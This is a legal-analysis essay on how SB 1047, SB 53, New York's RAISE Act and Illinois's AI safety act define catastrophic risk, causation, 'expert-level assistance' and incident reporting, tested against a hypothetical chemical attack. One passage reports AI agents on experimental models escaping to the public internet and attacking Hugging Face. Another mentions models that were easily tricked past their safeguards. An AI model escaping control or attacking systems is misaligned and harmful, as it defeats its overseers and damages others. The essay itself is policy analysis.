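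In the example, the outcome largely depends on what counts as "the information." The individual facts were public, and if the attacker could have found them with ordinary searches, harm from those facts was excluded. It is a separate question whether a useful selection of public facts is itself new information. The developer would have a harder time excluding harm from the model's corrections. When the attacker described a mistake and the model explained how to fix it, the answer concerned that person's own work, and no public source contained it. The developer would have to argue that the answer only applied general principles that anyone could look up.

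Harm from information outside the exclusion could still be a critical harm if the model had materially enabled it, but the developer was not automatically liable. The exclusion used the ordinary person as its standard even when the attacker was an expert. Suppose a professional chemist had used the model to retrieve a fact from a journal that no layperson would find. The exclusion would not have applied, but the chemist could easily have found the fact without the model, so it is doubtful that the model enabled the harm.

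### Whether "materially enabled" meant a but-for test

Supporters also argued that "materially enabled" set a high standard. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supports the bill, relies on another exclusion, for harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. According to the summary, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a but-for cause of the harm, and the developer would not be responsible if the attacker could have done the same thing anyway.

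The ordinary meaning of "enable" supports this reading. To enable people to do something is to make them able to do it, which is impossible if they already are. The word "materially" can only strengthen the requirement.

The exclusion cited in the summary repeats the words "caused or materially enabled", so it does not clarify their meaning. It only applies them to what the developer did instead of to the model. The bill also joined "caused" and "materially enabled" with "or". If enabling a harm required but-for causation, "caused" might seem to cover it already. Supporters of a but-for test can reasonably reply that people often say a poisoner, not the shop that sold the poison, caused a death. Adding "materially enabled" makes it clear that the attacker's crime does not automatically excuse the developer, and a but-for test could still apply.

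The legislature had deleted an explicit comparison with a world without covered models, and a court might also infer that legislators no longer wanted one. That inference would be weak, because the committee's stated reasons concerned robots and public information. The but-for reading is plausible, but the text does not require it. Under Lord Reid's approach in *Bonnington Castings*, any contribution above the trivial is material, and a judge who followed it could have treated a much smaller contribution as enough.

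But-for causation is also a yes-or-no test, whereas "materially" suggests a matter of degree. Some supporters of the bill thought a model that halved the cost of an attack would probably not count, because a determined terrorist would have paid double, but that one that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would. The example's threefold increase in the chance of success is nearer the low end, yet it would pass a plain but-for test. If everyone who would have succeeded with web search would also have succeeded with the model, then two-thirds of the successes with the model depended on it, so this attack more likely than not did too.

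The but-for reading has a more serious defect when several companies sell similar models. Suppose a rival's covered model would have given the attacker the same 3% chance. The attacker then did not need the first developer's model, so its release was not a but-for cause. If the next attacker uses the rival's model, the rival can make the same defence. California's special rule for two forces that were each enough alone would not help, because it applies only when both were at work, and each attacker used only one model. The February wording avoided this problem by removing all covered models from the baseline. The final public-information exclusion also disregarded what other covered models could provide. A court that adopted the supporters' reading would therefore have used different baselines for information and causation.

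### Reasonable care against unreasonable risk

The definition of critical harm mattered mainly because developers' duties depended on it. Before training, a developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards.

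Reasonable care is the standard of ordinary negligence law. It allows a developer to weigh the burden of a precaution against the danger, and it does not require the precaution to succeed. The June draft's wording had been stricter because it required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk. When the science of testing is immature, a careful developer may be unable to provide that assurance but can still show that it took care.

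The enrolled bill listed four considerations for judging a developer's care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The California Legislature's February text had included very similar factors for use in model jury instructions in lawsuits by injured people. The comparison with other developers would have favored a company that did better than its competitors, even if the whole industry was careless.

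The bill separately banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and this ban did not mention reasonable care. Taken literally, it would have required a developer to withhold a model if the remaining risk was unreasonable, even if the developer had done everything possible to make the model safe. A court would probably have considered the model's benefits in deciding whether the risk was unreasonable.

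These duties concerned risk at the time of the developer's decision, so the number of people later hurt did not settle whether the developer had breached them. In the example, if the developer's tests had indicated that the model could guide beginners towards attacks with hundreds of victims, releasing it could have been a violation even if sixty injuries are not "mass casualties". If thorough tests had found nothing, and someone later discovered an unforeseeable way to draw out the dangerous capability, the developer would probably have met its duty of care whatever the number of victims. Under the public-information exclusion, harm from information that ordinary people could find was not critical harm, so a developer could leave the risk of it out of the assessment.

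### When the Attorney General could act

In the February text, the Attorney General could seek civil penalties without showing that a violation had hurt anyone. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. But courts could order a violation stopped or a model deleted only after harm or in response to an imminent threat.

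The August amendments reversed this. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, the main penalty was available only for violations that had done harm or posed an imminent threat. The percentages stayed the same but now applied only to the cost of computing power, so the maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing power. Injunctions no longer depended on harm, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a developer to publish a missing protocol, or to hold back a dangerous model, before anyone was hurt. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the limit on penalties to concern about premature enforcement. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes the limit as applying to civil actions in general, but the enrolled text does not support that.

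In practice, the bill lost deterrent force, because a developer that broke the rules without causing harm would have risked little more than a court order. Most violations would have caused no harm, since the disasters the bill aimed to prevent are rare.

The trigger for penalties was also much lower than the threshold for critical harm. One injured person was enough, so in the example the Attorney General would not have needed to prove that sixty injuries were mass casualties. But the violation had to have "caused" the injuries, since this clause did not include "materially enabled". If the violation was a missing safeguard, the developer could still have argued that such a persistent attacker would have bypassed it.

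The Attorney General could also have sought damages. Injured people could not have sued under the bill itself, but it would not have affected their ordinary negligence claims.

### The veto

The Assembly approved the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the California Legislature's voting record. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He agreed that California should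 not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

The industry coalition had made a similar argument about size in April, in comments reproduced by the Senate Judiciary Committee. It called the definition of covered models both too broad and too narrow, since a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. This is a fair criticism, especially of specialised biological tools. The complaint about basic functions is only partly fair. The bill required a protocol and audits for every covered model, however harmless its uses, but prohibited release only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

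Newsom did not base the veto on the meaning of "materially enabled" or on the ordinary-person test. No court interpreted either, and the disputes about them were still unresolved when California's legislators began work on a replacement.

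## California's SB 53: "expert-level assistance" and a risk that must be material

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it that September. The Act mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle "catastrophic risk" and, unlike SB 1047, never prohibits them from releasing a model. Its definition of that term took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar wording.

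### The tests in the definition

AGORA's copy of the Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" that involves a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

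The harm threshold is the easiest test to apply. The dead and the seriously injured apparently count together, so the sixty people in the running example meet it. The Assembly committee's summary of the bill mentions only "more than 50 deaths", which would exclude the example, but the enacted text includes serious injuries. The Act does not define "serious injury", so if twelve of the sixty had only spent a night in hospital under observation, the count might fall to 48, which is too few.

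SB 53's definition could cover radioactive contamination that hurt nobody but cost $2 billion to clean up, if a court accepted the clean-up cost as a measure of damage. SB 1047's weapons clause did not cover such a case. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage under SB 53.

One chemical release is clearly a single incident. If the attacker had instead poisoned thirty people in one town and thirty in another a week later, the developer could argue that neither incident was large enough.

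The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the Act does not specify how probable the harm must be. Suppose ten people like the attacker use the model each year, and it raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model would then add about one attack every five years, a risk most people would call material. If only one such person used it each decade, it would add about one attack every 500 years. A court would presumably weigh that low probability against the number of victims, but the Act does not specify how.

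"Materially contribute" seems to require less than SB 1047's "materially enabled". People can contribute to something that would have happened anyway, but it is odd to say that they enabled it. Of the thirty successes in a thousand attempts like the attacker's, a but-for test would attribute to the model's release only the twenty that web search would not have produced. On a looser reading, the model contributed to all thirty if its help was more than trivial in each. The looser reading would also weaken a developer's defence that the attacker could have used a rival's model. The Act does not specify which reading is right.

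### What changed during 2025

An early version of the bill used the term "critical risk". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, the term required that the developer's activities "result in" death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion of damage. One listed way of causing such harm was "the creation and release of a CBRN weapon". That clause did not mention assistance from a model. The term mattered mostly for whistleblowers, because the bill then protected employees who reported such risks but did not require companies to publish safety plans.

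By July, legislators had replaced "result in" with "materially contribute" and added a separate list of "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to provide expert-level assistance with a weapon. The threshold was still 100 people. In its July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that this high threshold captured "only the most dire situations". The July draft also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so the two poisonings a week apart would have been counted together.

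The September amendments halved the casualty threshold, made the dangerous capabilities part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and added the exclusions. Lowering the threshold widened the bill, but most of the other changes narrowed it. According to the committee's September analysis of SB 53, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

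Incorporating the capabilities also changed which kinds of help counted as dangerous. The July list included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted text covers only cyberattacks in which the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A model that coached a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computers would therefore fall outside the cyberattack clause, even if sixty patients died. SB 53 now expressly counts a model's assistance to a human attacker only for CBRN weapons.

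### "Expert-level" by whose standard

Executive Order 14110 named the people it was worried about, non-experts. SB 53 grades the assistance and never says who receives it.

The phrase "expert-level assistance" could mean help as good as an expert would give, such as advice from a retired weapons chemist, however little the attacker knew. It could also mean help that an expert would need, with a problem that trained people get stuck on. Ordinary English allows both readings, since an expert-level crossword is one that only experts can finish, but expert-level advice is normally advice as good as an expert's. Assistance is more like advice than like a crossword, which favours the first reading.

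The legislative history mostly supports the same reading. Both Assembly committee analyses explain that each listed capability previously "would have required expert-level knowledge". The committee's comparison with search engines also concerns a model that guides its user, so it replaces an expert the user lacks. But the committee's example was a "previously unknown pathogen", which many experts would also find hard to make, so the passage does not rule out the second reading.

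The meaning of "expert-level" matters most when a model helps novices. If it means help an expert would need, the running example doesn't qualify, because no trained chemist would have needed the model's corrections. The law would then also not cover a model that turned thousands of beginners into mediocre chemists. If it means help an expert would give, the example might qualify, depending on whether elementary help counts as expert-level. Most of what a beginner needs is elementary, and an expert tutor would often give the same simple answers as a laboratory technician.

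It seems better to grade the months of help as a whole than to grade each answer by the knowledge it required, which would make much of the model's help technician-level. "Assistance" naturally describes a course of help as well as a single reply, and guiding someone from a first idea to a working plan requires an understanding of every stage, even if no single answer is difficult. Taken as a whole, the help in the example probably counts as expert-level, but a developer could reasonably disagree.

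Trained users raise the opposite problem, since a professional chemist may get superb advice from a model but hardly need it. The advice is expert-level on the first reading, but the developer can argue that it did not materially contribute to the attack. The user's skill therefore still matters, because it affects whether the contribution was material. Help below expert level falls outside SB 53's definition even if it was decisive for a novice. A model that tripled beginners' chances of success with merely competent help would not meet the definition, though it would fit the 2023 order's weapons clause fairly well.

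An advantage of SB 53's standard is that developers can test models against it without recruiting novices. They can ask specialists to grade a model's answers alongside answers written by people, without saying which are which. But the Act does not say what sort of expert the model should be compared with. A model might match a chemist with a doctorate but fall well short of someone who had worked in a state weapons programme. Good marks also do not show that a beginner could follow the answers in a laboratory.

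### Public information "in a substantially similar form"

SB 53 excludes the risk from information in a model's output if that information is already "publicly accessible" elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", not counting foundation models as sources. Unlike SB 1047's exclusion, the clause does not mention an ordinary person, so a developer can rely on an obscure journal that no layperson would find. This addresses the objection from critics that it is unfair to hold AI companies responsible for facts in any university library.

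The reference to "form" limits how much the exclusion helps the developer. A model that explains a dense paper in plain English gives the same facts in different words, and a beginner may be able to use only the model's version. If ease of understanding is part of a text's form, the exclusion does not cover the explanation. The earlier dispute over whether "accessible" meant obtainable or usable could therefore continue as a dispute over how much two texts can differ and still be "substantially similar".

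Copyright law uses a similar phrase, but it would be a poor guide here. Copyright protects an author's expression and not the underlying ideas or facts, and a paraphrased set of instructions can be just as dangerous as the original. A court would do better to ask whether the public source gives the same content about as completely and clearly.

In the example, the exclusion covers the individual facts if some website or textbook states them in much the same way. It probably does not cover the model's corrections, because they responded to one person's mistakes, and no public source would contain anything very similar unless someone else had made the same mistake and discussed it online. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers the organised plan, because only its parts were public. The clause also applies only to "information", so if a model ordered supplies for the attacker, the developer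 could not defend itself by saying that the relevant facts were already public.

Under SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information, no foundation model counts as a public source, whatever its size and whoever made it. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models. A developer therefore can't use SB 53's exclusion by showing that competitors' chatbots give the same answer. The Act defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, so a free AI tool built only to design proteins may count as a public source.

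AI-written text on the open web is harder to classify. If a user posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum and a later model gives the same answer, whether the exclusion applies depends on what counts as the "source." It applies if the source is the forum, because the information is then public, but not if the source is the chatbot that composed the text.

Treating the forum as the source fits the wording better, since people access information from a place, and a forum is not a foundation model. It is also workable, because nobody can reliably tell which web pages a model wrote. The drawback is that a dangerous answer would stop counting against later models as soon as somebody posted it. That would defeat the purpose of disregarding foundation models as sources, which was presumably to stop one model's answers from excusing the next model's.

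Tracing text to its origin would avoid this, but a chemistry textbook that its author drafted with a chatbot and then checked line by line would be hard to classify. As more people write this way, less new writing would clearly count as public. A court could reasonably treat the web page as the source unless the page merely relays a model's answers or stores them unedited. That rule would go beyond the Act's text, and someone would still have to prove where a page came from. A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by comparing its model with an archive of the web from before chatbots were common, though the Act does not require this.

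### Developers choose their own thresholds

SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they "approach" several subjects, including defining and assessing thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", applying safeguards and using outside assessors. They must follow the framework, review it each year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

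A developer's framework must address the risk the Act defines, but the developer sets the thresholds at which its precautions begin, and the Act does not require those thresholds to match the definition. A company could add safeguards only once a model made a beginner as capable as a trained chemist. The model in the example would probably not reach that threshold, even if its help to the attacker was "expert-level" as the Act uses the term.

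Critics object that SB 53 requires no particular mitigation, or perhaps none at all. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. The July draft would have required developers to explain their reasoning if they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Legislators evidently assumed such a release would be legal, and they dropped even the duty to explain it from the final text.

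The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation added in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. It expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, and details of weapons tests are an obvious candidate.

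Defenders reply that legislators did not know enough to write good technical standards. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, although they accept that California needs stronger testing and fuller incident reports. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the governor's working group, so this is partly a defence of his own design. Anthropic, which supported the bill, made a more commercial argument in a letter that the committee reproduced. It said that without the law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

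Anthropic's argument is sound but limited. SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, so the company cannot quietly abandon them. It can still abandon them openly by publishing a weaker framework with a justification. And if a company never promised much, there is little to enforce, so the law works best on developers who were already fairly careful.

No section of SB 53 orders developers to take due care, although the Act's findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A large developer incurs a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or departs from its own framework. A court would compare the developer's conduct with its own promises rather than with what a reasonable developer would have done. *What is California's AI safety law*, a Brookings Institution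 commentary, describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate, but the operative text doesn't support this.

The definition matters more directly when a company makes claims about safety, because frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. If a company said its model posed no such risk, the attorney general could check that claim against each part of the definition. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely took "expert-level" to mean help that an expert would need could cite the ambiguity in its defence.

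The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called it excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models. The groups argued that a law about dangerous models should not depend on a company's size, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An explainer from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models also fell below the computation threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than similar American models.

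### Incident reports and enforcement in 2026

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

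In the running example, the reporting duty could therefore depend on the meaning of "expert-level". The developer would have to report the attack if the model's help met that standard and the other tests were satisfied. If the help was only technician-level, SB 53 would probably not require a report, even though sixty people were in hospital. Either way, the developer would owe the victims nothing under the Act. According to a press release from Senator Wiener on the California Senate's website, SB 53 "does not impose any new liability" for harms caused by AI systems.

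The same press release says that developers must report "model-enabled CBRN threats", and the Assembly committee gave the example of a company detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Both descriptions seem broader than the enacted text, which refers to harm, not threats. If the developer had discovered the attacker's plans a week before the attack, nobody would yet have been hurt, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report, though the developer might well have called the police anyway. The 24-hour rule would not have required a report either, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents.

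The first prominent test of the reporting rules involved hacking rather than a weapon. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the Act, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also counted damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered the attack.

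Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *RTFB* that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in December, which would strengthen the Act.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws do not require fifty casualties or "expert-level assistance".

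The public cannot yet tell whether any developer has reported an incident involving a weapon. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

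## New York and Illinois: three causal tests and the spread of one definition

New York's legislators passed their own law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. They later replaced most of it with California's text. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the act had three different wordings for how much a developer's activities must contribute to an attack by somebody else.

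Both 2025 wordings defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a large developer "caused or materially enabled" through a CBRN weapon or a model that committed a serious crime on its own. SB 1047 had also used the phrase "caused or materially enabled", but New York's drafters added a sentence about human attackers.

The sixty people in the running example are fewer than 100, so the attack would not have been a critical harm under either version. To compare the causal tests, suppose for now that the release seriously injured 120 people.

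### "Substantially easier or more likely"

The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March, treated harm caused by a human attacker as a result of a developer's activities only if those activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to inflict the harm.

This test is the closest of the three to measured uplift. If an uplift study compares people who use a model with people who do not, a difference in success rates is evidence about "more likely", and a difference in time or effort is evidence about "easier". In the example, the model tripled the attacker's chance of success compared with web search, which probably satisfies the test. "Easier" would also cover a model that let an attacker finish in four months instead of two years, even if the attack would have succeeded either way.

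A but-for test is harder to satisfy. Suppose the model had raised the attacker's chance of success only from 1% to 1.8%. Of every eighteen attackers who succeeded with the model, ten would have succeeded with web search, so any one attack would probably have happened anyway. The attack would then fail the but-for test, but a court could still find that an 80% increase made it substantially more likely.

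Like the but-for reading of SB 1047, the March test was weak when several companies sold similar models. If a rival's model would have helped the attacker just as much, the developer whose model the attacker used had not made the attack easier or more likely.

The reference actor was the actual attacker, so the same release could fail the test for a professional chemist and pass it for a beginner. A study can only estimate the average effect on people who resemble the attacker. The developer also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, but it is hard to see how a developer could make an attack substantially easier without materially enabling it.

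### A substantial factor, foreseeable and preventable

The New York State Senate kept the March test when it first amended the bill, but a second amendment replaced it before the final vote. Under the text that the New York State Senate passed in June, a human attacker's harm counted only if three things were true:

- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
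- the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

New York's standard jury instruction on causation treats conduct as a substantial factor in an injury if reasonable people would regard it as a cause. Jurors who read months of transcripts in which the model selected facts and corrected mistakes would probably regard the model's release as a cause. They might do so even if the attacker could have got equally good help elsewhere, so this condition tracks measured uplift less closely than the March test does.

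The second condition is stricter than New York's ordinary negligence law. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), the state's highest court held that another person's act does not break the causal chain if it is a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation the defendant created. The June text added the word "probable", which usually means more likely than not. Suppose again that ten people like the attacker use the model each year, each with a 3% chance of success. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 26% over one year and passes 50% during the third year. Whether an attack is "probable" therefore depends on how many years and how many users a court considers.

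Rarer attacks would never become probable in this sense, although rare disasters were the reason for the bill. A court would probably have looked for a looser meaning. It could also have noted that the condition concerned the attacker's "conduct", which might mean the attempt rather than its success. A developer that tests for misuse can easily foresee attempts.

The third condition compares the model with a safer version of itself. If the developer in the example had no system for spotting months of suspicious questions from one account, New York's attorney general could argue that ordinary monitoring would have stopped the attack. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had good monitoring and the attacker evaded it by using dozens of accounts. The model's uplift is the same in both cases, so this condition measures the developer's fault and provides little evidence of how much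 the model helped.

It also limited the bill's main prohibition, which barred developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Harm from human attackers did not count as critical if no design or safeguard could have prevented or reduced it, so the prohibition, read literally, was weakest for models that nobody could make safe. A court might have avoided this odd result by treating a decision not to release the model as a "safety protocol", though that would be a strained reading of the term.

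Neither 2025 version had a public-information exclusion, so the developer in the example would not have had a complete defence under either test just because everything the model supplied was already public. Under the March test, public information would still have mattered as part of the baseline, because a model that repeats easily found facts does not make an attack much easier. Under the June test, the developer could have used the information's public availability only as evidence that its activities were not a substantial factor.

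### California's definition replaces both

Governor Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) in March 2026. It repealed the June version, including the sentence on human attackers and the ban on deployment, and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. A court would now ask whether there was a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities would "materially contribute" to the harm.

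Developers had to apply both 2025 tests before releasing a model, even though the tests described an attack that had already happened. The amended definition fits the law's duties better in this respect because it concerns a risk, which a developer can at least try to assess in advance. However, it does not expressly compare an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't, so an uplift study is less directly relevant than it was under the March test.

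The amendment lowered the casualty threshold from 100 or more to more than fifty, so the sixty injuries in the original example are now enough. It also added California's requirement that the casualties come from a single incident. Under the 2025 versions, a prosecutor could have argued for adding up the injuries from several poisonings.

The other obstacles are the same as in California. The model's help must have been "expert-level", and the new public-information exclusion probably covers the individual facts but not the corrections. The developer also no longer benefits from the preventability condition, so good safeguards do not by themselves take an attack outside the definition and matter only because they lower the risk. Like the June text, the amended Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor "may be responsible" for the harm.

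### Why the text changed

Industry groups had criticized the bill before it reached the governor. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports a letter from the AI Alliance, an association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle. The group argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and that the bill set no clear standards for satisfactory safety procedures. The June text partly addressed the first objection by requiring that an attacker's conduct be reasonably foreseeable. The second objection was stronger because the bill required "appropriate" safeguards without defining the term.

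Hochul made a similar complaint when she signed the bill in December, writing that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, in the next session. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it. Legislators at first refused her opening proposal, which was nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

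She also wanted a common standard. In a statement reproduced in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025), she described the law as building on California's framework and "creating a unified benchmark". Eight days before the signing, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, so that companies would not face "50 discordant" state standards (summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A state that copies another state's law is less open to the criticism that state laws conflict.

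The complaint about specificity is harder to reconcile with the new definition. The amended Act is more specific about what developers must publish but less specific about causation, because "materially contribute" replaced three conditions that a court could at least have examined one at a time.

### What stayed stricter than California

The legislature won back some of what the governor's proposal had removed. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. City & State New York also points to two wording changes. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" catastrophic risk, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. A developer could describe an approach in general terms,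 but would find it harder to be that general about how it handles a risk.

In the example, the shorter deadline applies only if the attack qualifies as a critical safety incident, which again depends on whether the model's help was expert-level. The June text was stricter because it required developers to report unauthorised use of a model if that use gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". They might therefore have had to report the attacker's plans before anyone was hurt. Under the amended Act, as in California, they probably would not have to.

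Large developers must also file ownership statements with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help pay for that office. The office may make rules to implement the Act, a power that Cooley notes California's law does not give its agency. It could issue a rule explaining what it regards as expert-level assistance, or which baseline it will use to judge a model's contribution. The office could not change the Act's definition, and courts could reject its interpretation, but developers would have a more definite standard to test their models against.

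Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor, told City & State New York that the result was "the strongest law in the country". An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) argued that it goes no further in substance than SB 53. The article is right about the definition. Gounardes's claim was reasonable on deadlines and rulemaking until Illinois added audits.

Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine both wrongly describe annual audits as part of the law Hochul signed in December. The March 2025 version of the bill required audits, but legislators had removed the requirement by the June vote, so the governor's amendments did not remove an audit duty.

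### Illinois: the same definition, with an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk in the same words as the California and New York laws, except for how it writes numbers. The threshold of more than 50 people, the phrase "expert-level assistance" and the exclusions are all the same, so the example would raise the same questions in Illinois as in California.

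The definition of "deploy" differs slightly among the three states. In all three, sharing a model with someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, and Illinois adds "researching". If a developer gave a university laboratory access for research, and a student there used the model to plan the attack, the developer could argue that it had not deployed the model. The argument would seldom help, because catastrophic risk can also arise from developing, storing or using a model.

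Elsewhere the drafters combined the two earlier laws, taking the word "approaches" from California's and the 72-hour deadline from New York's. Illinois legislators had other bills before them in 2026, including SB 3444, which would shield some developers from liability. Another, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), took its title from California's law and proposed a public computing service called ILCompute, named after California's CalCompute.

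The main addition is an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require one. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party with experience in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

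The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, and must describe any "material deviations". Both terms are undefined standards of degree, and the law already depends on another. The Act refers auditors to generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants developed those mainly for financial statements. They are little help in deciding whether a chatbot's chemistry advice is expert-level.

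An auditor could do much of the work without answering that question. As in California, developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards it described. If the developer in the example had set its threshold too high for its model to reach, an auditor who checked only whether the company kept its promises would find nothing wrong.

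But the section under audit also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company had claimed publicly that its model posed no such risk, the auditor would have to interpret the definition to judge whether the claim was false. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the months of help were expert-level, and the company could rely on the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

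Auditors assess the company's compliance, and the Act does not require them to test the model. They may see unredacted documents, though the company can make them read the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to have the audit done is itself a violation. The published reports could eventually show which interpretations of the definition auditors accept, unless companies redact the reasoning.

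### Shared wording and shared ambiguities

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three "substantially harmonized" laws have created a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork". The laws share one definition but differ in their audits, deadlines and penalties, so each description is partly accurate.

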